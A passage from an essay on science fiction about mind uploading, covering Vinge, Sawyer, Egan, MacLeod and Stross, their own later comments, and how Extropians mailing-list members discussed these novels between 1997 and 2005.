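| Customer support | A week of training and work | They have begun a career |
| Message analysts | Three months | They have a summer contract |
| Two hardware researchers | One year | A doctorate depends on the result |

Reich isolates the long-running groups more strictly because they have more time to notice something wrong. The two researchers, Rob Lusk and Danny Eastland, are on their 1,237th run. In about nine months of outside time, they have done more than twelve centuries of work on the computers that hold them.

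Hanson's contract lawyer copies herself because she expects the copy to find life worth living. Reich's staff never agreed to anything, and he doesn't have to pay them because they disappear before payday. He doesn't have to torture them either, because they work hard out of belief in the job, and the restart preserves that belief. Dixie Mae wants to become steadier and to go back to her father with something to show for it. She can do neither if she only ever has one week, even if an identical run adds no new distress, as Vines argued, or a happy first day adds none at all, as Reich might say.

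Reich can't easily close one gap in his scheme. Rob and Danny can improve on their last results only if those results survive the restart, and they hide messages to themselves, which programmers call cookies, in the information that carries over. The e-mail is part of the same system. An earlier Dixie Mae helped write it because she knew which insults would make a later Dixie Mae angry enough to walk across the campus. Before her own time runs out, the current Dixie Mae advises on the next e-mail.

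It may not work for much longer. One of the improvements Reich has ordered would let him edit the uploads' minds enough to hide the contradictions in their dates and memories. The researchers have to make some progress on it, or he will become suspicious. Reich also has a spy among the uploads, a student named Victor, who expects to merge back into his original body. The Ellens tell Victor that merging is impossible and that Reich staged the demonstration he saw. Victor deletes himself to escape, so he never finds out whether they were right.

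### Edited killers

The murderer in Robert J. Sawyer's *The Terminal Experiment* (1995) exists only as software. Peter Hobson, a biomedical engineer in Toronto, makes three copies of his own mind. He edits one to model life after death by removing everything to do with having a body, and another to model immortality by removing its knowledge of ageing and death. He leaves the third unchanged for comparison. The copies escape into the computer network, people Hobson has reason to hate begin to die, and he has to work out which copy is responsible.

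The comparison is well chosen, because if an edited copy is the killer, Hobson can blame the edit, but if the unedited one is, he has learned something about himself. However, he has only one copy of each kind, and all three have had experiences since the scan that he didn't control, so even a confession wouldn't assure him that the edit was the cause. In *Permutation City, Greg Egan*, the reviewer Christian Sauve found that Sawyer treats uploading with an "oh yeah, cool!" enthusiasm, and thought Egan's Copy, who tries to exit as soon as he wakes, more realistic. He made the same complaint about James L. Halperin's *The First Immortal*. But a cheerful beginning suits Sawyer's plot, which depends on Hobson being careless with his copies.

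Egan's "Axiomatic" is narrated by a man who edits his own mind, though nobody in the story is an upload. Shops sell implants, inhaled as a powder, that rewire the brain to produce a chosen experience, trait or religion. The narrator wants to kill the man who shot his wife dead in a robbery, but he believes that killing is wrong. He orders an implant that will suspend the belief for a few days, and he kills the man. When the implant wears off, his old convictions and his grief return. He also remembers how restful it was to be certain that her death didn't matter, so he goes back to the shop for a permanent version.

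The time limit was a sensible precaution that Inoshiro's outlook lacked. The narrator gets his former values back and can judge the experiment by them. But he now remembers what it is like to be without them, and that memory is enough to make him give them up. A time limit may therefore fail to protect a person's values, because it restores them without erasing the memory of living without them.

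In "The Walk", a story in the same collection, an executioner offers his victim an implant that will make him share the executioner's philosophy and so accept his death. The victim has a reason to want the implant, but it also benefits the killer. Egan described a gentler case in "Reasons to Be Cheerful" (1997), in which treatment for a brain tumour leaves a young man with voluntary control over his emotional reactions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that this makes him question where his will comes from. Unlike Peer, who left the choice to chance, this man has to choose what will please him, and he can't base the choice on his preferences because those are what he is choosing.

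### The fast folk

Of these authors, only the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod writes about open war between humans and uploads. In *The Stone Canal* (1996), a company uses uploaded minds, many of them copied from the dead, to run its machines in space. Some of these minds, which humans call the fast folk, begin to think much faster than people, rebuild themselves and lose interest in the company's plans. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), their descendants live on Jupiter, and computer viruses broadcast from there have made electronics unsafe across the solar system, so people on Earth calculate with mechanical and chemical machines.

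The title refers to the force that guards humanity against the Jovians. Its narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, wants to bombard them with comets before they can do anything worse. The best argument for her plan is that if the Jovians think hundreds of times faster than people, they could turn hostile and finish their preparations before humans had time to respond, which gives humans a motive to strike first. The novel also calls the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase that The American Interest borrowed for its account of the genre.

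But the same argument would justify attacking any fast mind, whatever it intended, and would give the fast minds a reason to strike first. Ellen's decision is also easier because she doesn't think uploads are conscious, so to her the comets would destroy machines and not people. The narrator of "Learning to Be Me" believed the same of jewels until he found out that he was one, but the belief only led him to avoid his friends.

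### A processor for one decision at a time

*Singleton* (Egan, 2002) is about a danger that doesn't depend on uploading. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of history. Ben, a student in Sydney, sees two men beating a kitchen hand in an alley. He starts to walk away, then turns back and helps save the victim. Years later he is convinced that other versions of him kept walking, and that whenever he decides to do something good, he does the opposite in other branches.

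He designs a computer called the Qusp, short for quantum singleton processor. It isolates itself from its surroundings during each step of a calculation and interacts with them only when every bit is definitely a zero or a one. A mind running on it therefore makes the same decision in every branch where it faces the same circumstances. Its choices never cause a split, though the world around it still splits, and the mind receives different information in different branches.

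Ben tests the design with a simulated mouse in a maze. With the shielding on, the mouse takes the same route in all ten thousand trials. With it off, the routes vary, but this could be chance. So he uses a second quantum computer in place of the outside world, which keeps the evidence of any splitting inside the laboratory. He tests whether the two machines are in a joint state in which the mouse has taken hundreds of routes at once. A mouse that had taken only one route would pass this test about one time in a hundred, and this one passes repeatedly. When he restores the shielding, the results fit a single route.

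In a newsgroup exchange, Kennaway and Egan (2008) discussed whether the Qusp collapses the wave function, which would mean reducing several possible outcomes to one. Egan replied that it in effect runs a mind on a classical computer in a quantum world.

Ben and his wife Francine raise a daughter, Helen, whose mind runs on a Qusp. Software grew her from her parents' genetic data, much as Konishi grew Yatima from a seed, so she isn't an upload. The Qusp doesn't prevent ordinary copying, and Helen has backups. She mentions them at nine, when protesters surround her school and she insists on going in. The law gives her almost no protection and would treat her abduction by the crowd as theft. At fifteen she runs away, and about three years later her father finds her chained to a bed on a barge in Louisiana, where her captor is selling her to a customer. She had assumed that her parents had given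 up and started one of the backups.

One of Ben's colleagues had dismissed this danger, saying that anyone who wants obedience can write ordinary software and anyone who needs a conscious worker will find humans cheaper. Vinge's professor is a good counterexample to the claim about cost, since an upload that costs nothing to hire and works a thousand times faster is cheaper than any human. Ordinary software would not satisfy Helen's captor, because he wants somebody who can suffer.

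It isn't clear that the Qusp does Helen much good. Francine worries beforehand that they may be depriving a child of a billion other lives. Helen also makes the same decision in every branch where she faces the same situation, so when she decides badly, no other version of her gets it right. As a teenager she accuses her father of making her to soothe his own fears. After the rescue she is glad that her choices are her own, and says it wouldn't comfort her to know that some other Helen had handled things better.

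Egan used the Qusp again in *Schild's Ladder*, a novel published the same year (Egan, 2002). Cass, a physicist, has sent herself 370 light-years as pulses of ultraviolet light and now lives in a body two millimetres high. She thinks of being a singleton as "a hard-won prize", even though every decision means giving something up. Her decision to make the trip has separated her from her friends on Earth by 740 years, counting the journey home.

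Cass's processor makes her choose once, but it can't make her go on wanting what she chose. She could live in a simulation with her old body and a breakfast of fruit and oats, but she refuses. She reasons that someone who can become anything has an identity only if she sets her own limits. But she is about to spend up to five years at the station, and she suspects that by the end her limits may look like masochism. So she keeps asking whether she has set them in the right place, which she wouldn't have to do if she had an outlook.

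### Common and uncommon dangers

The most common danger is that somebody else gets hold of a mind and runs it for their own purposes. This happens in Egan, Platt, Vinge, Morgan and MacLeod, and the culprits range from petty criminals to the courts. Altered values appear in Sawyer, Egan and Stross. Doubt about who survives the procedure recurs throughout Egan and also appears among Morgan's Catholics. Only MacLeod depicts war with fast uploads, and only Egan depicts the branching mind. Economic displacement is central to *Accelerando* but almost absent elsewhere. Reich's uploads must be doing work that somebody else used to be paid for, but Vinge never shows those people.

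The five authors' agreement about theft and captivity is weaker evidence than it seems, because kidnappings and murders make better thrillers than a slow fall in wages. The authors also didn't reach the idea independently. In Vinge's story, when the two Ellens realise what Reich has done to them, they start listing earlier stories in which it happened, including ones by Frederik Pohl, Moravec, David Brin and Vinge himself.

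## What Egan and Stross said about their own books

Egan and Stross have discussed their sources and intentions outside their fiction, whereas Vinge let his characters name some of his sources. Most of Egan's and Stross's comments came many years after they wrote the books, when they knew how readers had interpreted them.

By March 2007, readers had been raising the same points about *Permutation City* for almost thirteen years, so Egan answered six of them in *The Dust Theory*, a page on his website. On *Greg Egan's Home Page*, as it stood in April 2026, he asks people not to invite him to give interviews.

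### The dust theory

Egan wrote in 2007 that he took the theory behind Elysium, in which scattered events can form a world, "not very seriously", but that he knew of no convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers had argued that a series of mental states can be conscious only if each state causes the next. Egan replied that the theory treats causality as nothing more than correlation between states, so the objection assumes what is in dispute.

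Egan doubts the theory because the universe is more orderly than it needs to be for observers to have a lasting sense of existing. If every arrangement that contained such observers were real, he reckons, chaotic surroundings would be billions of times more common than uniform laws, and nearly all observers would find chaos around them. We find the same simple physics everywhere, so he concludes that the theory in its pure form is probably false.

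In reply to Egan's argument, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *getting over dust theory* suggests that lawful worlds may contain more observers. This has some force, because the argument depends on how many observers live in each kind of world, and Egan counted only the worlds. If chaotic worlds outnumber lawful ones by billions to one, a lawful world would need billions of times as many observers as a chaotic one to even the odds. That isn't absurd if a chaotic world usually holds one short-lived mind and a lawful one holds whole civilisations.

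Egan's dissatisfaction with the theory also explains the novel's ending. If the pure theory were true, Elysium should have lasted. He let the Lambertians' laws override Elysium's to suggest a deeper principle that the Copies had missed, but he admitted he had never managed to make it precise.

Egan also conceded that the computer in Durham's experiments almost certainly couldn't calculate a mind's state ten seconds ahead without going through the steps in between. A workable version would calculate every step in order but store the results in increasingly obscure codes, and Egan thought many readers would give up if he explained this. He agreed that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state follows from his initial state however the machine calculates it. The Copy would therefore report the same experience whether or not the theory was true.

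In December 2009 Egan added a correction from a mathematician, Yair Glasner. Durham wants proof that he is sane, so he starts his universe in a "Garden of Eden", a state that no earlier state could have produced. If he can later trace his history back to it, he reasons, no other past could account for his experience. Glasner pointed out that a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill undermines this. Suppose a universe has eight possible states, each of which leads to exactly one next state. If nothing leads to one of them, the eight states have only seven possible destinations, so at least two must lead to the same state. Somebody in that state can't tell which of the two came before. The theorem extends this to infinite grids like Durham's, so a universe that can have a Garden of Eden must also have states with more than one possible past.

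The person who posted *getting over dust theory* had read Egan's dismissal of the theory but was still haunted by it more than a year after finishing the novel. People can also come to believe something similar without getting it from Egan. He recommends Moravec's essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, which a reader showed him, and calls its ideas essentially identical to dust theory.

### Evolving minds by killing them

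Egan's biggest regret about the novel was that he had treated the evolution of intelligent life in the Autoverse uncritically. He realised only some years later that anyone who really evolved life this way "would have to be utterly morally bankrupt". Billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die on the way from microbes to intelligence. Our own ancestors struggled and died in the same way, but in Egan's view that doesn't entitle us to inflict it on anyone else. The synopsis Egan put online the same day contains no hint of this.

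In the novel the Copies are the ones in danger, but by 2007 Egan was worried about the creatures they had made. He also thought the question might soon arise outside fiction. He did not object to evolving simple, specialised programs, but he called it an abomination to breed, test and kill millions of sentient ones. He thought an artificial intelligence made that way would have every right to despise its creators.

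Thirteen months later, *Interzone* published Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), in which a billionaire, Daniel Cliff, does this. He owns a processor far faster than anybody else's and wants to use it to evolve a conscious mind. He offers the job to Julie Dehghani, a leading researcher, who turns it down for the reason Egan gave in his self-interview. Daniel asks whether she isn't grateful to exist, despite what her ancestors suffered. She says she is, but that nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately and humans could not have come about any other way.

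The second part of her reply is weaker than the first, since Daniel's creatures couldn't have come about in any other way either. Her case has to rest on the creatures who suffer and die along the way, because the survivors' gratitude can't excuse those deaths, and on her belief that patient research could produce a different mind without such suffering and death. Daniel also says that if he doesn't do it, somebody worse will. When she asks how his project would stop that person, he can only answer that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable.

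Daniel hires someone else. The creatures are crab-like animals called Phites that live in a simulated world. Daniel's team erases ten million of them in an instant to make room for a few thousand promising ones, and later starves hundreds of millions of tribes to force the survivors to develop language. Daniel tells himself that their suffering is shallow. Then he finds "grief" in an alphabetical list of what the Phites talk about, and orders that no more of them die. The order comes too late for the creatures they are grieving for, and Konishi's test for self-awareness in *Diaspora* may come too late in the same way.

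Daniel is still only as kind as he needs to be. He stops the Phites from having children because he can't afford the hardware, and he runs software called the Thought Police to suppress ideas he dislikes. When he explains himself to a Phite named Primo, Primo asks why he didn't wait for a big enough machine or leave the job to his grandchildren. Eventually the Phites make a small universe and escape into it with Daniel's processors. The escape leaves him with burns over most of his body, and in hospital he plans to do it all again.

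The story also makes fun of transhumanists. Julie jokes that the modern version of Pascal's wager is to flatter as many of them as possible in case one becomes God. Daniel's chief engineer resigns and mocks him for believing in "that fantasy where überdorks battle to turn the moon into computronium" and for dreaming of Matrioshka brains. Manfred proposes both in "Lobsters", though Egan doesn't mention Stross, and other people discussed these ideas too. Reviewing the collection *Crystal Nights and Other Stories*, Publishers Weekly praised the title story as a pointed critique of technologists who like the idea of enslaved creations. The reviewer also mentioned that Egan had stopped writing for a time to campaign for the human rights of refugees in Australia. That may have affected how he saw the Lambertians, but he himself says only that he had thought about the idea properly.

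### *Zendegi* and its targets

Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) is about a more modest kind of copying, but as with the Phites, the copy would exist because somebody else needs it to do a job. *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan* (Letson 2010) describes how the heroine, Nasim, helps to map the brains of finches at MIT and later works for a virtual-reality company in Tehran. According to Gizmodo, Martin, a dying Australian journalist, asks her to help preserve a copy of his mind inside the company's game, so that his son will always have a father.

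Nate Caplan, one of the novel's transhumanists, announces that his IQ is 160, offers Nasim half a million dollars to be the first person she uploads, and refers her to his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. Other transhumanists, in the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, plan to build a machine that will design a better machine, and so on until something godlike emerges, perhaps within hours. A billionaire gives the project his fortune in the hope of immortality, but he dies disappointed, and his five billion dollars turn into "nothing but padded salaries and empty verbiage".

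A LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, identified the targets of the satire. Hanson had started the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who argued that a machine able to improve itself could quickly become superintelligent. The post called the satire ironic because Yudkowsky had described *Permutation City* as the best science fiction book ever written and had said that *Diaspora* affected his whole train of thought about the Singularity. It also quoted a reviewer who found the satire feeble because Egan was too nice and not a good enough mimic. Neither remark addresses Egan's charge that a rich man's fear of death could pay for a lot of talk.

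If Yudkowsky reported his debt to *Diaspora* correctly, the novel helped to form a view of the future that Egan later ridiculed. Egan's own testimony could not have revealed that influence.

### Stross and the Extropians list

Stross has been much more willing to talk about his work. Around the twentieth anniversary of *Accelerando*, he told the news agency AFP that he had been trying to "bottle up all the future shock I was living with" when he was an overworked programmer at a dot-com start-up and felt close to a nervous breakdown. He named the Extropians mailing list as one of his inspirations, and remembered "some interesting and very odd people" there who discussed self-improving artificial intelligence, the Singularity, frozen bodies and space colonies. He believes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil "strip-mined" the same conversations for his books.

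This is an author's memory from more than two decades later, but the stories support it. The word "extropian" appears in "Lobsters", so by 2001 Stross knew the word and expected at least some of his readers to know it. In this case, a novelist took ideas from transhumanists. An Extropian who found *Accelerando* convincing may have been reading ideas from his own mailing list, in which case his agreement would be poor evidence that the book had persuaded him.

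Stross doesn't seem to have shared the list's politics, which he remembers as strongly libertarian. In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, an online discussion from November 2003, he said that he tended to vote Liberal Democrat, which made him a boring middle-of-the-roader by British standards (Stross, 2003). In *Charles Stross* (2005), a Locus interview that appeared six months before the novel, he complained that the world effectively has a planetary government on autopilot, run by treaties and trade rules, with nobody to complain to when things go wrong. The description also fits Manfred's self-running companies in *Accelerando*, though he wasn't talking about the book. This complaint is a better guide to what worried him at the time than his later remarks, because he made it before he could know how readers would receive the book.

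Stross judges transhumanism more harshly in the AFP interview. He discusses TESCREAL, a label that the researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres gave to a group of movements including transhumanism, Extropianism and longtermism. He sees these movements as the result of bright former Christians with an interest in technology reinventing religion. One of his current projects involves holy wars over who will set the rules in an upload heaven that nobody has built. The interview is from the 2020s, so it doesn't show whether he held these views in the 1990s.

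### What he remembered in 2026

In May 2026, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Stross corrected a reader who dated a passage of *Accelerando* to 2005. Posting as cstross, he replied that he had written it in 1998 and that *Asimov's* had published it as "Lobsters" in 2002. The publication date is a year out, since both the novel's front matter and Locus give June 2001. (Locus makes a slip of its own by ending the series with "Elector" in December 2004, when the novel's front matter lists "Survivor".)

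No publication record can confirm that Stross wrote "Lobsters" in 1998, but the date is plausible. According to Locus, he worked as a technical author and programmer until 2000. He said the whole project took five years, and Ace had already scheduled the book by November 2003. If he finished "Lobsters" in 1998, he could not have borrowed from anything the Extropians posted afterwards, though he might have done so in the later stories.

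In the same comment he told people never to let anyone call the novel "techno-optimistic or pro-AI". He wrote that by the end the human species is extinct except as simulations or memories in something that is arguably not alive.

The last chapter doesn't clearly support this, because Manfred's family is still living in New Japan. Stross is right if those people are only a machine's memories, or if people who have been scanned no longer count as human. A reader who thinks a good enough upload is the same person can accept all the novel's events and still deny that humanity has died out. But even that reader could hardly call the ending cheerful, since the Vile Offspring have driven everyone else from the solar system. Stross had published that part by the end of 2004, so his claim that the book isn't optimistic doesn't depend on his memory.

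Stross may not have had this ending in mind when he began. He told Locus that *Accelerando* was originally just "Lobsters", which seemed to demand a sequel, and that halfway through the sequel he had the "insane idea" of nine stories about three generations. So his remark about extinction describes a plan he made after writing the hopeful opening, and readers of "Lobsters" in the magazine in 2001 could not have known what would follow.

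Stross has also described a danger of uploading that he explored more or less deliberately in *Glasshouse* (2006), a novel set several hundred years after *Accelerando*. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he said that it began as a thought experiment based on Philip Zimbardo's prison study, in which volunteers played guards and prisoners. He wanted to impose gender roles in the same way on people from a society that had outgrown them. The idea then grew. Uploading made the characters practically immortal, but it also let malevolent people edit their minds, which raised the question of what the winners of a war might do with the losers.

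In that interview he denied that science fiction writers predict the future, and called them popular entertainers who are sometimes right by accident. Five months later he insisted on Hacker News that the direction of events had been obvious in the late 1990s. The two views are compatible, since a writer may notice a trend without claiming to know where it ends. But readers don't always make that distinction. One replied to his comment by praising the novel as a "very tangible and possible future" that had stayed with him after a single reading. Another said that the Wikipedia article about it was enough to give him an existential crisis, though he admitted that several other works had affected him earlier.

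## What readers on the Extropians mailing list wrote, 1997–2005

Members of the Extropians list discussed some of these novels within a few years of publication, whereas Stross's readers on Hacker News were recalling a book they had read years earlier. Ten web searches of the list's archive, by title, author and danger, produced a sample of 30 posts, 27 of them from 1997 to 2005. Twenty-one of those 27 discuss or recommend fiction. Nine are about Egan, nine about MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* and three about Stross. Only the posts about MacLeod discuss a novel as a warning about uploads, and the man who explained that warning most fully then rejected it.

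The sample is only 21 posts about fiction, written by ten people. Two of them, Hanson and the Australian writer Damien Broderick, wrote nine of the posts. In *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, Kane counted about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors on the original list. One folder of a surviving copy, indexed as *Extropians*, holds 1,633 messages. The searches did not cover the archive's full text, and none was specifically for value drift, so they could easily have missed a warning. People who post also differ from people who only read. A subscriber whom *Permutation City* had frightened out of wanting to upload might have said nothing or left the list.

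The record has gaps too. The early list was for paying members, who weren't allowed to share posts with outsiders. Yudkowsky (1999) lamented another member's report that nobody had archived the early days, but More (1999) replied that an archive did exist. The public archive starts only in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server, as More (1996) told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles*. A commenter under Kane's post noted that the successor list's archive starts about a year and a half after the old one stops. The latest post about fiction in the sample dates from May 2002.

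### Two reviews in October 1997

In October 1997, More was choosing books for the movement's reading list and asked for comments. He called Egan one of his favourite science fiction writers and promised to include the story collection *Axiomatic*, but he was "not so keen" on *Permutation City*. Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Re: Extropian Principles reading list* that *Permutation City* was required reading, a rating he did not give even to Vinge's *True Names* and *Marooned in Realtime*.

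To make his case, Yudkowsky quoted a passage in which Peer mocks petitioning governments. Peer says that human rights are for people who want to play at being human, and he pulls out his own heart, which keeps beating in his hand. Yudkowsky loved this account of uploading because it was truly alien. In the novel, Kate has good reason to want a lobbyist, since a weather project has stopped her and Peer for ten hours. Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention this, and he didn't criticize how Peer lives until 2008.

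More gave no reason for his preference. He can't simply have wanted something more cheerful, because the title story of *Axiomatic* ends with a man returning to a shop to have his conscience permanently removed. More admired that story and still led a movement that looked forward to redesigning minds. Neither man wrote that the book he liked had made him more cautious about uploading.

Yudkowsky took a lesson about danger from another Egan novel, *Quarantine* (1992). He recommended it as a technical study of why nobody can control "humans or Powers" (Vinge's word for superhuman minds) by giving them arbitrary goals and turning up the strength. In *Quarantine*, an organisation installs absolute loyalty to itself in people's brains but can't control how they interpret that loyalty. Some of them reason that only the truly loyal can say what the organisation really is, which leaves them free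 to defy the people who run it.

Yudkowsky thought Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would also fail to control artificial minds. He introduced this remark as his own aphorism, so the novel may have illustrated a view he already held. He was also writing about controlling minds in general and didn't apply the lesson to uploads.

Five days later Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, reviewed Egan's new novel for the list. He summed it up as "WOW!!!" and praised its huge scope and its physics, which had sent him back to his old topology notes to sketch diagrams. He named no danger. He listed gamma-ray bursters among the book's attractions, between nanotechnology and wormholes, although the burst in the novel kills most of the people who still have bodies. He may have been avoiding spoilers.

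Sandberg also remarked that Egan could not make his characters too alien, because readers have to identify with them. The characters copy themselves, merge and rewrite parts of their minds, yet they remain "pretty human in many ways". If he is right, novelists will tend to understate value drift. A mind that had drifted very far would be a more serious warning, but few readers would follow it through a whole book. Egan partly avoids the problem with Peer, whose passions are common ones, such as woodwork, and are strange only in their strength and in how he acquires them.

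### What readers took from Egan

A month later, a thread on a chip connected to living neurons turned to "Learning to Be Me", which Damien Sullivan had just come across. Broderick (1997), in *Re: NEWS: neurochip; LIT: Egan and uploading*, was surprised because he had supposed the story's jewel was by now a standard idea in discussions of uploading. Sullivan (1997) answered that most of the uploading he had met in fiction worked by scanning. He had not seen anyone on the extropian websites and mailing lists suggest putting a small neural net in the brain to imitate its owner for twenty years.

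Fiction may well have influenced Sullivan, since a story gave him an idea that the movement's own discussions had not. But the idea was about how to upload someone. Neither man mentions in his post that the surgeons destroy the brain, or asks whether anyone should refuse the operation.

Broderick was still recommending Egan in February 2000, when he told the list in *what it's like to be uploaded* that anyone with a new model of the experience would have to "tussle with the versions Greg has devised" (Broderick, 2000). In 1996 a member had asked whether an uploaded copy would be the same person. Broderick (1996), in *Re: Uploading, info theory, and threads of consciousness*, pointed him to Egan's fiction and then gave his own answer, which he didn't attribute to Egan. He said that a copy that leaves the original alive is somebody else, and that if anyone offered him a lethal injection in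 exchange for a perfect copy, or a hundred of them, he would swear and go home. He was disputing the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that a perfect emulation built billions of years from now would still be you.

Members who discussed *Permutation City* wrote mostly about the dust theory. In the thread *Upload rehearsal?*, Sandberg (1996) envied the characters their unlimited computing power. Hara Ra, another member, objected that a physical machine must be running their world somewhere, and that on limited hardware one simulated second might take a million years. Sandberg replied that this wouldn't matter to a member of Solipsist Nation. Peer says the same in the novel, but Kate worries about who will keep the machine running in the meantime, which Sandberg didn't address. Broderick (1996) passed Sandberg's thoughts on to Egan, who wrote back that the theory needs only a single 0 and a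 single 1, arranged over and over.

The theory came up again in April 2000. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: Permutation City*, preferred a version in which every consistent mathematical structure exists. The programmer Hal Finney (2000) was more bothered that Durham had come to believe the theory through personal experience, and asked somebody to remind him what the experience was. He had read the novel long before and had forgotten the details, including the experiments on a Copy who can't get out. A year later a member complained that he had reread the book several times and still had trouble connecting with it. Broderick (2001), in *PE[R]M[UT]ATION[CITY]*, replied by explaining the book's anagrams.

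None of these posts mentions the Copies who end themselves within minutes, or the market that can stop a poor Copy for hours. Readers may still have noticed both, since people are more likely to write to a mailing list about a puzzle like the dust theory than about a scene that needs no explaining.

At least one reader seems to have judged fiction by beliefs they already held. Avatar Polymorph (1998), listing favourites, graded Egan as "transhumanist-aware" but not fully "Singularity-aware" until his latest novel. In September 1998, while Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) were arguing over the Singularity and Vinge was answering them through Hanson, Sullivan used Vinge's fiction to suggest that companies are already superhuman minds of a kind. He described the High Beyond, the part of Vinge's fictional galaxy where advanced civilisations trade with backward ones, then repeated the description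 almost word for word with "the West" in its place. Vinge was less enthusiastic in the discussion than in his stories. He thought that uploading alone would give only "weak superhumanity", because running faster would not make anyone greater within themselves.

### *The Cassini Division* as an accusation

Hanson (2000) wrote in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* that the villains of MacLeod's novel were "people like us". In his summary, a faction of technically minded people in space seizes resources, kills many of the others and uploads more of them as slaves. At Jupiter it makes millions of copies to do its dirty work, and its members grow into enormous combined minds that lose themselves in virtual reality. A character named Ellen is temporarily uploaded and discovers that uploads are conscious after all. Humanity still destroys every mind on Jupiter after viruses from the planet take over some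 visiting ships.

Hanson concluded that MacLeod thought the technology would work but the Extropians' selfishness would ruin them. He accepted that people on the list struck outsiders as more selfish and less cultured than average, and that ordinary people fear giving such people power. But he denied that this mattered, because he thought that broad social forces cause most change and that coalitions of many kinds of people control any organisation big enough to have power over others. He called the idea of a few nerds taking over the world from an obscure laboratory "just fantasy".

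That is a reasonable objection to the first half of MacLeod's plot, but it doesn't rule out the slavery. The pirates in Hanson's own *Extropy* article needed only a stolen file to run a mind as a slave. Widely shared values wouldn't necessarily protect uploads either, since most people on Earth in the novel share Ellen's original belief that uploads feel nothing.

The thread then turned to whether the book was a warning at all. Hanson read it as a critique of Extropians that expressed a common feeling about them. On that reading, the novel is evidence about public opinion in 2000, not about uploads. He also saw a pattern in which machine minds that keep human form, speed and ways of thinking are good and the others are bad. Broderick called the pattern an accident of the stories MacLeod had told, and no more his doctrine than the mechanical computers were. Hanson replied that a novel has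 a point of view whatever its author believes, just as an academic article has an argument even if the same author argues the opposite elsewhere. For a study of influence, Hanson's argument is stronger, because most readers of one novel don't know the author's other opinions.

Andrew Lias (2000) reported that MacLeod had publicly said he intended only one moral, that posthumans should finish upgrading themselves before they turn aggressive. Lias also complained that the plot requires supposedly godlike minds to be weak and short-sighted, and Hanson agreed. The criticism is fair, but it implies a greater danger than the story depicts, since more competent minds would probably have won.

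Two members came closer to accepting a warning. J. R. Molloy (2000) replied to the suggestion that people might welcome the fast folk as their successors by saying that minds able to persuade us of this would be more dangerous, not less. Sullivan (2000) wrote that Hanson was basically right, and that the Jovians threaten humanity because they come from selfish and aggressive people, whom he identified by adding "(Extropians.)". He recalled that these people had bragged about the coming extinction of the human race, as he said many on the list did. He thought fast minds with a different starting point would be better, though not necessarily ideal. He was warning about whose values the first uploads would carry, and gave no reason to avoid uploading altogether.

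### The same fears without the novels

In other threads, list members worried about slavery, editing and wages, but the sampled posts didn't argue from novels. In a July post, *Re: Upload Economics*, Finney (2000) described a trap he had found while reading a paper by Hanson. Uploads might all prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand, though the total is a billion either way. Yet each upload might choose to make one or two more copies of itself, and together they would drive the wage down to a level none of them wanted.

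Nobody on the list was more alarmed about editing than Stross. He joined the thread *Uploads and betrayal* in November 1999, at first to calm the discussion. Stross (1999) doubted that anyone yet knew enough about the brain to say whether uploading was possible. If it was, he expected years to pass before uploads and people had to compete for computing power, because converting a solar system takes time. "Where's this paranoia coming from?" he asked. *Accelerando* allows for such a delay, with decades between the lobsters and the loss of the inner planets, but its ending is much closer to the paranoia he had questioned.

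Within days he was himself worried that if people can change what they want, other people can change it for them, and that some governments will. Robert Bradbury (1999) replied that anyone silly enough to put a publicly accessible control for their desires on the net deserved the consequences. Hanson (1999) agreed that a regime might do it and asked how well its subjects would compete. Unhappiness prompts people to try something different, he argued, so citizens whose rulers had crudely made them happy might do badly. But he allowed that happily subservient creatures might do well, and that this could happen whether or not it offended anyone.

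Stross thought a mind would stay private only until somebody built tools to get into it. He based his case on Britain's camera networks, its internet monitoring and a proposal to lock up dangerous people before they had committed a crime. He expected governments with the means to adjust citizens until they fitted in, and he counted most Extropians among those who would need adjusting. He mentioned Orwell's Big Brother and *Star Trek*'s Borg in passing, but he didn't argue from any story about uploads. In his own story "Troubadour", two years later, Manfred's mind runs partly on other people's processors and on his cat, which is close to the carelessness that Bradbury had laughed at.

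### Stross and his readers

Evidence that Stross's fiction influenced the list is harder to find than evidence that the list influenced him. In *Re: Singularity in the newspapers*, posted in February 2000, Stross (2000) named Vinge and Moravec as the obvious sources for an article on the Singularity and added Bradbury's Matrioshka brains, which he called "truly mind-blowing". Manfred proposes the same structure in "Lobsters", published sixteen months later. Stross is therefore right to remember the list as an inspiration for at least one large idea.

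Stross also recommended his own stories to list members. In August 2001, during a discussion of whether artificial minds would have interests of their own, he suggested the October/November issue of *Asimov's*, which contained "Troubadour", to anyone who wanted a deeper attempt at the question (Stross, 2001, *Re: The Myth of the Monstrous Machine*). The following May, he announced that "Lobsters", which he said dealt with extropian themes, had reached the Hugo shortlist (Stross, 2002, *Re: Stross's post-Singularity novels*).

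Two weeks later Finney (2002), in *Lobsters by Charles Stross*, told the list that parts of the story read "like an Extropian chat room come to life", a resemblance he enjoyed. He found the style a little modern for his taste and a sex scene uncomfortable, but he liked the uploaded lobsters and the colourful world on the edge of the Singularity. He didn't mention the lobsters' fear of being copied or Manfred's argument for giving them a contract, although he had already been worrying about the welfare of copied uploads two years earlier.

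Two searches of the successor list for *Accelerando* found no posts, so the sample contains no reaction there to the finished novel and its much darker ending. In the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Chris Hibbert (2006) called the book "a rousing tale" and wrote that Stross "has been hanging around the extropians email lists and it shows".

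## Robin Hanson's economics of copying compared with the novels

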